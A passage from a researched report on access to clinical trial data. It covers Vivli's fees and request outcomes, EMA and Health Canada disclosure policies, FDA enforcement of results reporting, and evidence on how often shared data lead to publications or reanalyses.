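The owner of each trial's data decides whether researchers can download it. Pfizer does not allow downloads. Vivli's *Academic Data Contributor Data Use Agreement* lets universities and other academic owners allow them if the researcher also signs an addendum on data security. Researchers can also download documents and summary results through a quicker process that can skip the review panel.

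Requesting data is free. Vivli's 2025 prices for the secure environment depend on how powerful a computer the team needs and how long it takes:

| Environment | Free period | Price per day after that |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with R, Python and Stata | 365 days | $12 |
| Premium, with more computing power and SAS | 90 days | $25 |
| Larger machines, some with graphics processors | None | $50 to $280 |

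Two years in the standard environment would therefore cost a team $4,380, and two years in the premium environment would cost $16,000, while Yale's users pay nothing. A funded research group could budget for these fees, but it would be harder for volunteers like the team that reanalysed Study 329, and Vivli can cut off researchers who do not pay.

### How many requests succeed, and how long they take

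Vivli (2026) published these totals for October 1, 2026:

| | Total |
|---|---|
| Trials listed | 8,711 |
| Participants in those trials | 6.37 million |
| Requests submitted | 2,233 |
| Approved | 1,054 |
| Denied | 281 |
| Withdrawn by the researcher | 865 |
| In progress | 228 |
| Publications | 646 |

The outcomes add up to more than the number of requests, so some requests must be counted under more than one outcome. Partial refusals probably explain most of this. If one company refuses and the researchers continue with the other companies' trials, Vivli publishes the refusal even though the project went ahead. Approved, withdrawn and current requests total 2,147. If those three groups do not overlap, at most 86 requests had refusal as their only outcome.

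Many more requests, almost two in five, were withdrawn. Not all of these withdrawals were deliberate, because Vivli staff also treat a request as withdrawn if the team goes three months without revising it or replying, according to Vivli's October 2026 guide for researchers. Some teams may have given up after learning that a company would not share an essential trial, but the totals do not separate them from teams that lost interest.

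Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) states that "more than 800 research proposals have been approved this year", up 33 percent since the previous annual meeting. The 800 must be a running total rather than one year's approvals. Vivli had already approved 342 requests by November 2022, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022). Another 800 in 2025 alone would have brought the total to at least 1,142, which is more than Vivli reported a year later. If 800 was the running total in October 2025, a 33 percent increase means about 200 approvals in the preceding year.

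The number of publications has grown faster. Vivli celebrated its 200th in 2023, and the total has more than tripled since. That total may include conference presentations as well as journal articles, because Vivli's contract uses "publication" for both.

Vivli aims to provide data two to five months after a request. This allows 21 days for the owners' review, 30 for the panel's review and 30 for the owners to upload the data, plus time for paperwork and any revisions. A team that wants to add a company to its request or revise its statistical plan may have to go through the full review again, which could take another two to five months. Vivli shows owners the average time that owners and panels take to decide, but its public totals don't include waiting times, so researchers have only the targets to plan by.

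### Pooling rheumatoid arthritis trials

A shared platform is most useful for questions that no single company's trials can answer. Vivli's *2024 Progress Report* (2024) describes an example, a project on the biological drugs that competing companies sell for rheumatoid arthritis. Many patients with this disease have particular antibodies in their blood. Kaoru Takase-Minegishi and colleagues pooled 28 randomised trials to examine whether these patients respond differently to the drugs from patients without the antibodies.

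Articles about trials often report only the average result for all participants. With articles alone, the team could have used only those trials whose articles gave separate results for patients with and without the antibodies. Vivli gave the team previously unpublished data. The extra trials also matter because patients without the antibodies are usually a minority, so one trial may include too few of them for a reliable comparison. But the two groups may also differ in other ways, and pooling more trials does not remove that uncertainty.

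Another project in the same report combined data from trials of two drugs for type 2 diabetes. Its results suggested that taking both might protect patients better against heart disease.

### Antibiotic resistance and the European Health Data Space

Vivli also runs a register of data on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Companies that sell antibiotics monitor how well their products still work in different countries. Seven of these companies supported the register, according to Vivli's *2023 Progress Report* (2023). As with the Infuse reviews, there was funding to get the data used. In April 2023 Wellcome funded a competition for the best uses of the data.

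In Europe, companies may soon lose some of their control over access. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force on March 26, 2025, sets rules for reusing health data in research. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* explains that it covers 17 types of data, including clinical trial data, and requires each member state to have a health data access body to govern access. Key provisions should begin to apply by March 2029. On March 10, 2026, Vivli founded Vivli Europe, a Dutch foundation with its own board, which helps data owners prepare for the regulation and aims to give researchers clearer routes to the data (Vivli, 2026). MRCT Center's *From Policy to Practice* describes forums that the centre and Vivli held on the regulation in 2025, after which they submitted three comments on draft guidelines. Only drug and biotechnology companies were invited to the forums,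 although Vivli claims to represent researchers' interests too.

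## Release by regulators in Europe, Canada and the United States

On Vivli, as on the older platforms, researchers can study only the trials that companies agree to share. Regulators could release clinical study reports without that agreement, because a company must send them these reports before it can sell a medicine. For decades regulators treated the reports as the companies' secrets. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) stopped doing so after a dispute over two diet pills.

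### Two diet pills and the European Ombudsman

In June 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the EMA for the protocols and clinical study reports of 15 placebo-controlled trials of rimonabant and orlistat. The centre belonged to Cochrane, an international network that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. EU law gives citizens a right to documents held by EU bodies, with some exceptions, and the EMA refused the request under the exception that protects commercial interests. It later added that removing patients' details would take a lot of work and leave documents of little value.

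The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman's office inspected the reports and found nothing commercially confidential in them. In 2010 the Ombudsman concluded that the refusal was maladministration. He could not force the EMA to release the documents, but the agency agreed to do so that August, and the researchers received them in early 2011. By then rimonabant had been off the European market for about two years because of its psychiatric side effects.

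In late 2010 the EMA also adopted a general policy of releasing clinical study reports to anyone who asked, once it had ruled on the medicine. Requesters did not have to give a reason, submit a research plan or sign a contract. By April 2013, before GSK had opened its own website to requests, the agency had released about 1.9 million pages this way.

### Tamiflu

The new policy soon helped another Cochrane team. Governments had stockpiled Roche's flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) for a pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia and kept people out of hospital. A 2006 Cochrane review had supported that belief. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the review's conclusion about complications was based on an article that pooled ten company-sponsored trials, eight of which had never been published in full.

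The Cochrane reviewers, who came to include Peter Doshi, asked Roche for the data. They declined Roche's offer of access under a confidentiality agreement, and Roche then sent them only parts of the study reports. In 2011 the EMA sent them the reports it held, but these were incomplete too. The agency had never asked Roche for the missing sections, and a regulator can release only what it has collected. The reviewers and the *BMJ* continued to press Roche publicly, and in 2013 the company handed over the full reports, with some redactions. GSK supplied the reports on its rival drug, Relenza.

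The team's new review, published in 2014, used the full reports of 46 trials instead of journal articles. Twenty of the trials were on Tamiflu, which Britain alone had spent £424 million stockpiling. In adults, the drug shortened the time until symptoms eased by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Fewer patients on Tamiflu reported pneumonia, but the difference disappeared in trials that had used a detailed form to diagnose it. The drug also caused nausea and vomiting.

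Morten and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they write that research on Tamiflu's trials established that the massive stockpiling was a poor use of public money. A patient-level analysis in the *Lancet* in 2015, funded by a grant from Roche, found 63 percent fewer hospital admissions with Tamiflu among patients with test-confirmed flu, although few patients in either group went to hospital. The Cochrane team objected to analysing only those patients because the drug may affect the antibodies that some of the tests measure, which would make the two groups no longer comparable. The trials also mostly enrolled otherwise healthy people with seasonal flu, so they provide limited evidence about a severe pandemic. But governments had bought the drug without being able to examine most of the trials, and the study reports were enough to show that the evidence that it prevented complications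 had been weak.

### The companies go to court

Competitors can use a right of access as easily as researchers can. UCB, a Belgian drug company, asked the EMA for reports on AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira, then the best-selling medicine in the world. Boehringer Ingelheim asked for reports on Esbriet, a treatment for lung scarring made by a small American firm, InterMune. The EMA decided to release the reports, and AbbVie and InterMune sued in 2013.

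In April 2013 the EU's General Court barred the EMA from releasing the reports until the court had ruled. In November the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set those orders aside and sent the question back to the General Court. AbbVie dropped its suit in April 2014 after agreeing on a redacted version with the EMA, and InterMune later dropped its own. Neither case produced a judgment on whether clinical study reports were confidential.

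That judgment came on January 22, 2020, in two other cases. PTC Therapeutics had tried to stop the EMA from releasing a study report on Translarna, its drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health had tried to protect toxicology reports on a flea treatment for dogs. Both argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the court, had agreed with them in 2019, but the Court of Justice rejected the argument. It held that the EMA may release a report unless the company identifies particular passages and explains how disclosing them would harm its commercial interests. It also held that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical.

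The rulings put the burden on the company, whereas the EMA had previously put it on the researcher. Companies now seldom prevent release entirely. According to the annexes to its 2025 annual report (European Medicines Agency, 2026), the agency gave full or partial access in response to 309 requests that year and refused 14, 10 of them to protect commercial interests. In another 52 cases it did not hold the document.

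The main obstacle is now the wait. The agency closed 475 requests in 2025 but ended the year with 65 in progress and 421 that it had not started. At that pace, it would need about a year to clear the existing requests. Academics also have to queue behind the drug industry, which makes more requests than anyone else:

| Requester | Requests received in 2025 | Pages released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
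| Drug industry | 336 | 68,333 |
| Academic and research institutes | 137 | 19,895 |
| Consultants | 86 | 48,697 |
| Lawyers | 65 | 18,734 |
| Patients and consumers | 47 | 11,395 |
| Healthcare professionals | 29 | 30,395 |
| Media | 11 | 4,282 |
| Others | 21 | 5,999 |

The two columns do not match exactly because some of the pages went to people who had applied in earlier years. More than half of the pages went to the industry and to consultants, many of whom presumably work for it. The companies that warned that disclosure would help their competitors were right about who would ask. It is less clear whether disclosure has harmed them, since they can request their competitors' documents too.

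### How Policy 0070 works

Release on request helps only people who know what to ask for and can wait. In October 2014 the EMA adopted a second policy, Policy 0070, under which it publishes clinical study reports on a website without waiting for a request. The policy was a reduced version of the 2013 proposal that had alarmed the industry. It covered reports first and left patient-level data for a later phase.

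The policy covers medicines that companies submit for approval across the EU. It originally applied to new applications from January 1, 2015, and to applications for new uses or new forms of an approved medicine from July 1, 2015. The EMA also publishes reports on medicines that it turned down or that companies withdrew. Johnson & Johnson's terms with Yale, by contrast, exclude uses that regulators rejected.

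For each application, the EMA publishes the company's overview and summary of the clinical evidence, the clinical study reports, and three appendices to each report: the protocol, a blank case report form, and the statistical methods. An outsider can therefore check without asking permission whether the company changed a trial's outcomes, as SmithKline Beecham did in Study 329.

The company and the agency prepare the documents together. The current timetable comes from Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*, a presentation by the head of the EMA team that runs the scheme, and from Certara (2025), a firm that helps companies comply with it:

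1. About three months before the EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion on the medicine, the agency sends the company a list of the documents it intends to publish. The company has two weeks to dispute the list.
2. The company marks every passage it wants to black out, either to protect people's identities or because it considers the content commercially confidential. It must submit this proposal no later than 30 days after the committee's opinion.
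3. The EMA reviews the proposal and recommends changes, and the company submits revised documents. This takes up to 84 days.
4. The EMA publishes the result within 120 days of the opinion.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential, according to *Clinical data publication*, its guide to the policy. For each passage a company proposes to redact, it must explain how disclosure would undermine its economic interests. Certara warns its clients that the EMA rejects redactions of anything already public and of whole paragraphs or pages, and that most submissions should need few commercial redactions or none. Each remaining redaction appears as a black box with a red label, so readers can see that something is missing and why.

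Personal details are harder to deal with. Nearly anyone can read the documents the EMA publishes, so a company has to remove more than it would for a secure analysis environment. The company can rate the risk of re-identification as high, medium or low, based on features such as how rare the disease is and how many patients and hospitals took part. Or it can calculate the probability that someone could single out a participant. Of the 92 applications and other procedures for which the EMA published documents in 2025, companies used the first method for 40, the second for 31 and a mixture for 17. The other 4 contained no personal data. The EMA also publishes each company's account of its method and of how much useful information was lost.

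Anyone with an EMA account can view the documents on screen, but readers must give more details about themselves to download and print them. The terms forbid readers from trying to identify patients or using the reports to win approval for a competing product. Nobody reviews readers' purposes or qualifications, and volunteers like those who reanalysed Study 329 would not have to work through a remote-desktop "periscope".

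The policy does not cover medicines approved only by national authorities, trials that independent researchers ran and never sent to the EMA, or reports of side effects in individual patients after approval. A separate law, the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, fills some of these gaps. Since January 31, 2022, it has made sponsors disclose protocols and summary results for trials that take place in the EU, whether or not the medicine reaches the market. It requires full study reports only if the trial later supports an application for approval.

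Patient-level data remain the largest gap. The EMA never started the second phase it had planned in 2014. Certara reports that patient-level data were originally part of the 2025 expansion of the policy but that the agency left them out. A researcher who wants to reanalyse individual records must still go to a broker or the company.

### Five years of silence, and a backlog

The EMA opened the website on October 20, 2016, with over 100 clinical reports, according to Citeline's *It's Started*. In the site's first year, the agency published documents on 50 medicines. But Britain's vote in June 2016 to leave the EU forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and at the end of 2018 it stopped publishing to save staff time for the move. The Covid-19 pandemic prolonged the suspension. The agency made an exception for Covid vaccines and treatments, but published no new reports on other medicines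 for about five years.

The EMA could set Policy 0070 aside when money and staff ran short because it was a policy adopted by the agency's own management board, not a statute. Companies did not need to win in court to keep their reports off the website during those years. People could still request individual documents, because EU legislation gives them that right.

The agency restarted publication for medicines with new active substances on which the committee gave an opinion from September 2023 onwards. The first of these packages appeared in January 2024. In 2025 the agency extended publication to nearly all other new applications, and to major changes such as a new use for an approved medicine. It left out generic drugs and biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines. Castle, Blaney and Dirkzwager (2024), in *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing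 Authorization Applications*, explain that applications for these products usually contain little clinical data and that few people looked at them when the EMA used to publish them.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published 5,370 documents in 2025, with more than 2.4 million pages, almost twelve times as many as it released on request. About 98 percent of the pages came from the section of the applications that contains the study reports. The documents came from 92 procedures, 49 of which were first applications for approval. *Chapter 2* of the agency's annual report describes this output as in line with 2024. So the wider scope has not yet produced a visible increase, perhaps because the new applications take time to reach publication.

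The EMA will publish a package from its backlog only when someone files a request for it, and will then post the documents on its website for everyone. Certara counted nearly 1,800 packages in the backlog in early 2025. If each package corresponds to one procedure, publishing them all at the 2025 rate would take almost 20 years. The EMA considered releasing them in date order or from a priority list, but Quigley told companies that this would take a great deal of staff time and might not give the public what it wanted soon enough.

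This is a sensible way to ration the work, and it should lead to the release of the reports that matter most to researchers. But the requests go through the same system, which had 421 unstarted cases at the end of 2025. The missing years also include many medicines that doctors now prescribe widely. For those, European researchers have roughly the same access they had under the 2010 policy.

### Peter Doshi and Health Canada

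In 2014, Canada's drug regulator, Health Canada, gained the power to share a company's confidential business information without the company's consent or knowledge. The EMA has never had this power. Under Vanessa's Law, named after a teenager who died after taking a prescribed stomach drug, the health minister may give the information to someone who works to protect or promote public health. The law did not say whether the recipient had to keep it secret.

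Doshi, by then at the University of Maryland and an editor at the *BMJ*, asked for unpublished trial data on five products: Tamiflu, Relenza and three vaccines against the human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. Health Canada was willing to provide the data if he signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. Iacobucci reports in *Canadian government ordered to release unpublished Tamiflu data in landmark ruling* that the agreement would have stopped him from publishing anything about the data.

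He took the government to court and won in July 2018. Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court found it unreasonable for Health Canada to impose the confidentiality requirement. According to *Precedent pushing practice* (Doshi, 2018), the judge ordered the regulator to hand over the complete clinical study reports and all electronic datasets from the same trials, including participant-level data. The order covered more than the EMA publishes.

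The data use agreements at Yale and Vivli also require researchers to keep the records confidential, but leave them free to publish their findings. Health Canada had asked for the findings to be kept confidential too, which would have made the access nearly useless for public scrutiny. A regulator can evidently set worse terms than an industry-funded broker.

However, the ruling gave data to only one researcher, under a power that the minister may choose not to use. Health Canada was already planning a scheme for everyone else. It had issued draft guidance on April 10, 2018, three months before the judgment, under which it would ask manufacturers to remove personal details, according to Bereskin & Parr's *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher*. So the court did not cause the scheme, although Doshi hoped the ruling would push it further.

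Under new regulations that took effect in March 2019, most of the clinical information in an application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada makes its final decision. Companies can still protect descriptions of test methods that only they use, and information that they did not use to support the product's approved purpose. Health Canada publishes the rest on a public website. It began with new drugs and also accepts requests for older ones and for higher-risk medical devices, which the EMA does not cover. The scheme does not include patient-level datasets, so Doshi's court order did not become a general rule.

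Canada also wrote its scheme into regulations, so officials cannot suspend it as easily as the EMA suspended Policy 0070. The two regulators now share some of the work. One reviews the documents common to both applications and the other accepts the result, provided that at least 70 percent of the documents overlap and the two decisions fall within six months of each other. This saves the company from redacting the same reports twice under different rules.

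### The American law of 2007

The FDA has held the world's largest collection of trial data since the 1960s. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress made companies give their trial data to the FDA before they could sell a drug, but it did not require the FDA to show the data to anyone else. A bill that would have required this disclosure failed in 1978. In 1984 the industry persuaded Congress to weaken a similar provision, using arguments about privacy and trade secrets that it would later repeat.

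After the scandals over Vioxx and paroxetine, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required disclosure. One of its two main parts, as Morten and colleagues explain, requires the FDA to publish an approval package within 30 days of approving a new drug. The package includes a summary of the company's trials and the agency's analysis of them. In 2014 researchers used one of these packages to find errors in how Roche had reported its Tamiflu trials.

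The second part requires sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing a trial, for all but the earliest trials of products that the FDA regulates. They must also post the protocol and statistical analysis plan. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, runs the site and checks each submission. Sponsors may black out trade secrets in a protocol but not in the results. The law does not cover patient-level data or full clinical study reports, so an American researcher gets less from it than a European gets from Policy 0070. But the American law applies to far more trials, including many whose products never reached the market.

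NIH took until 2016 to issue the detailed rules, and the industry opposed them. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a lobby group, warned that early disclosure might "undermine incentives to innovate". AdvaMed, which represents device companies, threatened to sue, arguing that publishing trade secrets would amount to the government taking private property without compensation. NIH issued the rules anyway and even extended them to products that the FDA had not approved. No company or trade group has sued over them.

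Morten and colleagues conclude that no real harm to privacy or innovation followed. The evidence on privacy is fairly good, because summary results contain no individual records. The evidence on innovation is weaker, since nobody can count the drugs that companies decided not to develop. But companies had a strong reason to publicize any such losses they could find, and they stopped complaining and began to comply instead.

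The gains are easier to see. By 2022 sponsors had posted more than 51,000 sets of results, and about half of those trials had no results in the published literature. In 2014 researchers compared the website with journal articles and found at least one discrepancy for nearly every trial they examined.

### Many missing results, few penalties

The law effectively came into force only for trials whose results were due after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an independent website from Oxford University's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science that tracks compliance. About 78 percent of trials had reported results when Morten and colleagues wrote in 2024, based on the site's data. Many reported late, and experts estimated in 2021 that fewer than half of the trials covered by the law reported on time.

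The FDA's own figure is worse, with no results on the site for 29.6 percent of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely to fall under the law (FDA, 2026). The FDA and the tracker may not have counted the same trials, so this does not prove that compliance has fallen. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not disclose which years it examined or how many of the trials were of drugs rather than devices. On either figure, between a fifth and a third of results are missing almost two decades after Congress required them.

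The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing trial, and the government can freeze research grants, but as of 2024 the FDA had imposed no fines. It starts with a private warning, called a pre-notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor does not respond, the agency can issue a formal notice, which it publishes, and only then a fine. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026. The FDA issued its first formal notice in 2021 and had issued 8 by April 2026.

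A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to do more. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to commit to fines, saying they were at its discretion. It is reluctant partly because Congress gave the FDA and NIH this work without funding it. Congress also divided responsibility between the two agencies, which lets each blame the other.

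Yet the few warnings the FDA has sent worked well. Morten and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of several dozen of these letters, in which the FDA did little more than tell sponsors that their trials might be breaking the law. More than 90 percent of the recipients supplied the missing results, typically within a few weeks. After the FDA promised in 2020 to begin issuing formal notices, the overall reporting rate rose from 60–65 percent to 75–80 percent. Some of that increase may have come from old trials that reported for other reasons, but recipients of the individual letters responded too quickly and consistently for coincidence to explain it.

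On March 30, 2026, the FDA tried the same approach on a much larger scale. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not passed NIH's quality check. Fines of $10,000 a day for each trial would in theory total more than $30 million a day. The reminders asked for voluntary compliance and came before any pre-notice. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). If both were formal notices, the FDA has now issued at least ten such notices.

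Whether reminders are enough depends on why the results are missing. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the March mailing, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think only a few companies do this. In their experience, sponsors miss deadlines, the employee in charge leaves, or the company no longer exists. The quick replies to the FDA's letters support their view, since a company set on hiding a bad result would be unlikely to post it within weeks of a polite warning. But the sponsors who ignored the letters, for whom Congress created the fines, may include the ones with the most to hide.

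## How much the platforms were used, and what came of it

Yale, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and Vivli handle requests differently, but all three keep most patient-level data inside a secure system. The table compares them with a public scheme that has much looser rules. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, opened this scheme in November 2012 to share data from two very large cancer screening trials it had run (Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues, *Data sharing in clinical trials*, 2017).

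| | Yale (Johnson & Johnson) | ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | Vivli | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Yale | The company checks the request, then a panel judges it | Each owner, then usually a panel | NCI staff, who check only that the request is clear and the data can answer it |
| Who pays? | Johnson & Johnson | Mostly the companies | Members, plus researchers who need more than the free period | The US government |
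| Can researchers download the data? | Only by exception | No | If the owner allows it | Yes |
| Are refusals public? | Yes | Partly | Yes, with the company's name and reason | No, only approved projects |
| Is sharing voluntary? | Yes | Yes | Yes for companies | Yes |

Academics have less choice about sharing data than they used to. In 2022 Vivli's Rebecca Li told Clinical Research News that a new NIH policy would make sharing the default for research the agency funds, with data due no later than publication or the end of the grant. The policy does not cover trials that companies fund themselves.

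### Trials requested, requests approved, projects published

Claims about how well the platforms work are usually based on one of three percentages: the share of listed trials that anyone has requested, the share of requests that succeed, or the share of approved projects that lead to a publication.

In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2016, researchers at Duke University examined the proposals made to ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the YODA Project and SOAR, the scheme Duke itself ran with Bristol Myers Squibb. The three platforms listed 3,255 trials and had received 234 proposals, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). Of the proposals, 177 met the initial requirements, 113 led to a signed contract, and only one had produced a publication.

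A 2021 review covered six platforms, including Vivli. Researchers had made 1,201 requests on the four platforms that gave details of them, and 586 were approved. Of the approved projects, 95 had led to a journal article, and another 42 had reported results in another form, such as a conference abstract.

| | Trials requested at least once | Requests approved | Approved projects with a publication |
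|---|---|---|---|
| Three platforms, 2013–2015 | 15.5% | 66% | Under 1% |
| Four platforms, by 2021 | Not counted | 49% | 16% |
| NCI's two trials, 2012–2016 | Both | 91% | 13% |

The percentage of trials requested depends on which trials a platform lists. In the Duke study, researchers had requested about a quarter of the Phase III trials, the large late-stage ones, which implies that they had requested only about 8 percent of the rest. The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* reports that Yale's leaders compared the 15 percent on other platforms with more than 75 percent at Yale. Much of that gap arises because Yale adds trials on request. Vivli counted 5,566 "studies accessed" by October 2026, when it listed 8,711 trials, but it does not say whether a trial used by five teams counts once or five times.

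The approval rate depends mostly on how many proposals stop at the initial checks or are withdrawn, rather than on how strict the reviewers are. The panels in the Duke study rejected only 6.8 percent of the proposals that reached them. Most of the other unsuccessful proposals did not get past the initial checks. On Vivli, where 47 percent of requests have been successful, researchers have withdrawn three times as many requests as owners have denied.

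Only the last percentage measures whether access leads to new knowledge, and it is the easiest to misread. A project approved last month cannot have published yet, so a fast-growing platform will look unproductive. Zhu and colleagues found that 31 of the 199 approved projects on NCI's first trial, or 16 percent, had published by October 2016. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for how long each project had been followed, they estimated that 25 percent publish within three years of starting. For the second trial, the same correction raised the figure from 10 percent to 19 percent.

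Vivli was the youngest platform in the 2021 review and had the lowest publication rate, with articles from only 4 of its 84 approved projects. Its output rose from 2 papers in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*. Dividing its current publication total by its approved requests would overstate the share of projects that led to a publication, since one project can produce several. Older schemes provide the best evidence on the long-run rate. At a repository that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute has run since 2000, 30 percent of requests had led to a publication by 2016. Yale's rate is somewhat higher, at just under 40 percent.

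### Why use was low at first

Eric Peterson, who headed the Duke institute, blamed the early figures on "a failure to get the word out". Use did grow as the platforms became better known. Vivli received about 12 requests a month in its first four years and has received about 35 a month since. But the number of trials it lists has also more than tripled since it opened, which could explain the increase by itself.

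There is better evidence that the application process put people off. NCI let researchers download data from two trials without judging the scientific merit of their proposals. In four years it received 455 requests, almost twice as many as the three platforms in the Duke study had received for 3,255 trials. The comparison is not quite fair, because NCI's trials together had more than 200,000 participants and included lung scans that software developers wanted. About a quarter of the approved projects came from NCI's own researchers or the centres that had run the trials, but outsiders still won approval for 309.

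Yet NCI's users were not especially likely to publish, which suggests that review panels and secure environments were not the main reason researchers failed to finish. Easier access seems to bring in more projects without making each one more likely to succeed. Two of the four teams that used the Medtronic data also gave up, even though they could keep the files on their own computers.

Delay is a good explanation for why the Duke study found only one publication, because the oldest platform had been open for less than three years. Users disagree about which part of the process is slow. *Opening clinical trial data*, an account by researchers who submitted four proposals to ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, calls the process "time consuming and demotivating". But *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* reports that the site's form was easy to follow and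 took only 30 to 60 minutes. That team had difficulty because neither dataset it wanted was available at first, and it needed lawyers before it could get them.

A group at the university hospital in Rennes, France, tested access more systematically by requesting data from randomly chosen trials. The first of their two projects, *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022), sampled 62 of the 292 main trials behind medicines that the agency had recommended between 2017 and 2019. The researchers wrote to the 40 sponsors, sending up to three reminders, and went through Vivli or Yale where a sponsor required it. They received data for 10 trials, after a median wait of 253 days. Of the 52 trials whose data they could not get, 40 belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy. The most common reason for not sharing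 data, given for 13 trials, was that an extension of the trial was still running.

For the second project, the group sampled 62 trials already listed on Yale's site, Vivli or ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. The owners agreed to share about 90 percent of them, but the group had reanalysed only 21 when it withdrew its requests in early 2024. Naudet reports in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* that the group reanalysed all 6 trials on Yale's site, 15 of the 33 on Vivli and none of the 22 on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. He blames slow peer review of the study plan and slow contracting, which the pandemic made worse.

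Lack of money and skill is probably a bigger reason why projects stall after approval. In the Duke study, 77 of the 113 projects with a contract had no direct funding. Yale's leaders found that researchers' lack of expertise was the biggest obstacle to finishing an analysis. In a survey of 104 users of shared trial data, described in Applied Clinical Trials' *Establishing a Basis for Secondary Use Standards for Clinical Trials*, first-time users were much less likely than experienced ones to find all the trials they had obtained usable. Knowing the data may also have helped researchers from NCI and the trial centres, who published from 33 percent of their projects on NCI's first trial within three years, compared with 20 percent for everyone else, although chance could explain the difference. Even the Rennes group, which had a government grant and an experienced statistician, had to look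 for more money to finish its second project.

The companies had also prepared many trials before they knew which ones anyone wanted. This helps explain why most trials on the early lists attracted no requests. It also meant researchers often had to choose trials without enough information to tell whether the data would suit them. In the survey, 68 percent of users said it was important or critical to see a trial's protocol before requesting the data. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* lists poor data quality, unsuitable study designs and inadequate descriptions of the data among the reasons other researchers have given for the low number of publications.

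To deal with this problem, NCI wrote a guide of roughly 70 to 100 pages to the data on each type of cancer and had staff who knew the trials advise applicants. Its system cost about $290,000 to build and $26,000 a month to run. Of the monthly cost, $20,000 paid for programmers who worked out with applicants what data they needed and prepared custom files. With about nine approvals a month, the running costs came to about $3,000 per project, not counting the guides or the storage of scans.

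### New questions and checks on old answers

Most researchers wanted the data for questions that the original trials were not designed to answer. Of the 113 projects with contracts in the Duke study, 50 were secondary analyses of a treatment's effect, for example in a particular group of patients. Another 31 looked for factors that predict how patients respond, or studied the disease itself. Only 5 aimed to validate a trial's main result. The study's lead author, Ann Marie Navar, told Clinical Informatics News that "validation studies just haven't been done" (*Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases*, 2016).

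The 2021 review found even fewer checks, only 4 among 586 approved projects, and just one of those was at Yale. This seems to conflict with Yale's own count, in which 24 of the first 100 requests were at least partly for checking earlier findings. The review probably classified each project by its main purpose, while Yale counted every aim a researcher mentioned. Either way, few researchers requested data mainly to check earlier findings.

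Answering new questions can be just as useful to patients, as Yale's tuberculosis data and the epilepsy comparisons showed. But such examples are easier to find than evidence of the overall benefit. In *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*, Ohmann, Moher and colleagues reviewed 98 studies of data sharing and found that few had examined its real impact. Those few relied on substitutes such as citation counts.

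Researchers have little to gain from checking someone else's trial. Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* that universities reward new publications, and that people often question whether confirming a known result is worth publishing. Some scientists consider routine checking a poor use of scarce statisticians. The researchers behind a well-known British trial of badger culling made this argument, and said they had published their data mainly so that others could ask new questions. A later reanalysis of those data produced substantially different results.

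Estimates of how often a reanalysis changes a trial's conclusion differ widely. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), a review in *JAMA*, found only 37 published reanalyses of patient-level data up to March 2014. Thirteen of them, or 35 percent, reached a different conclusion about which patients to treat or how many. In the Rennes group, Siebert and colleagues reproduced the main conclusions of all ten trials they obtained, though for five of them they first had to consult the company's analysis plan or resolve a discrepancy. In the group's unfinished second project, 18 of 21 trials were reproducible, and a second statistician had yet to check the other three. An earlier survey, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues' *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018), also found that most reanalyses confirmed the original results.

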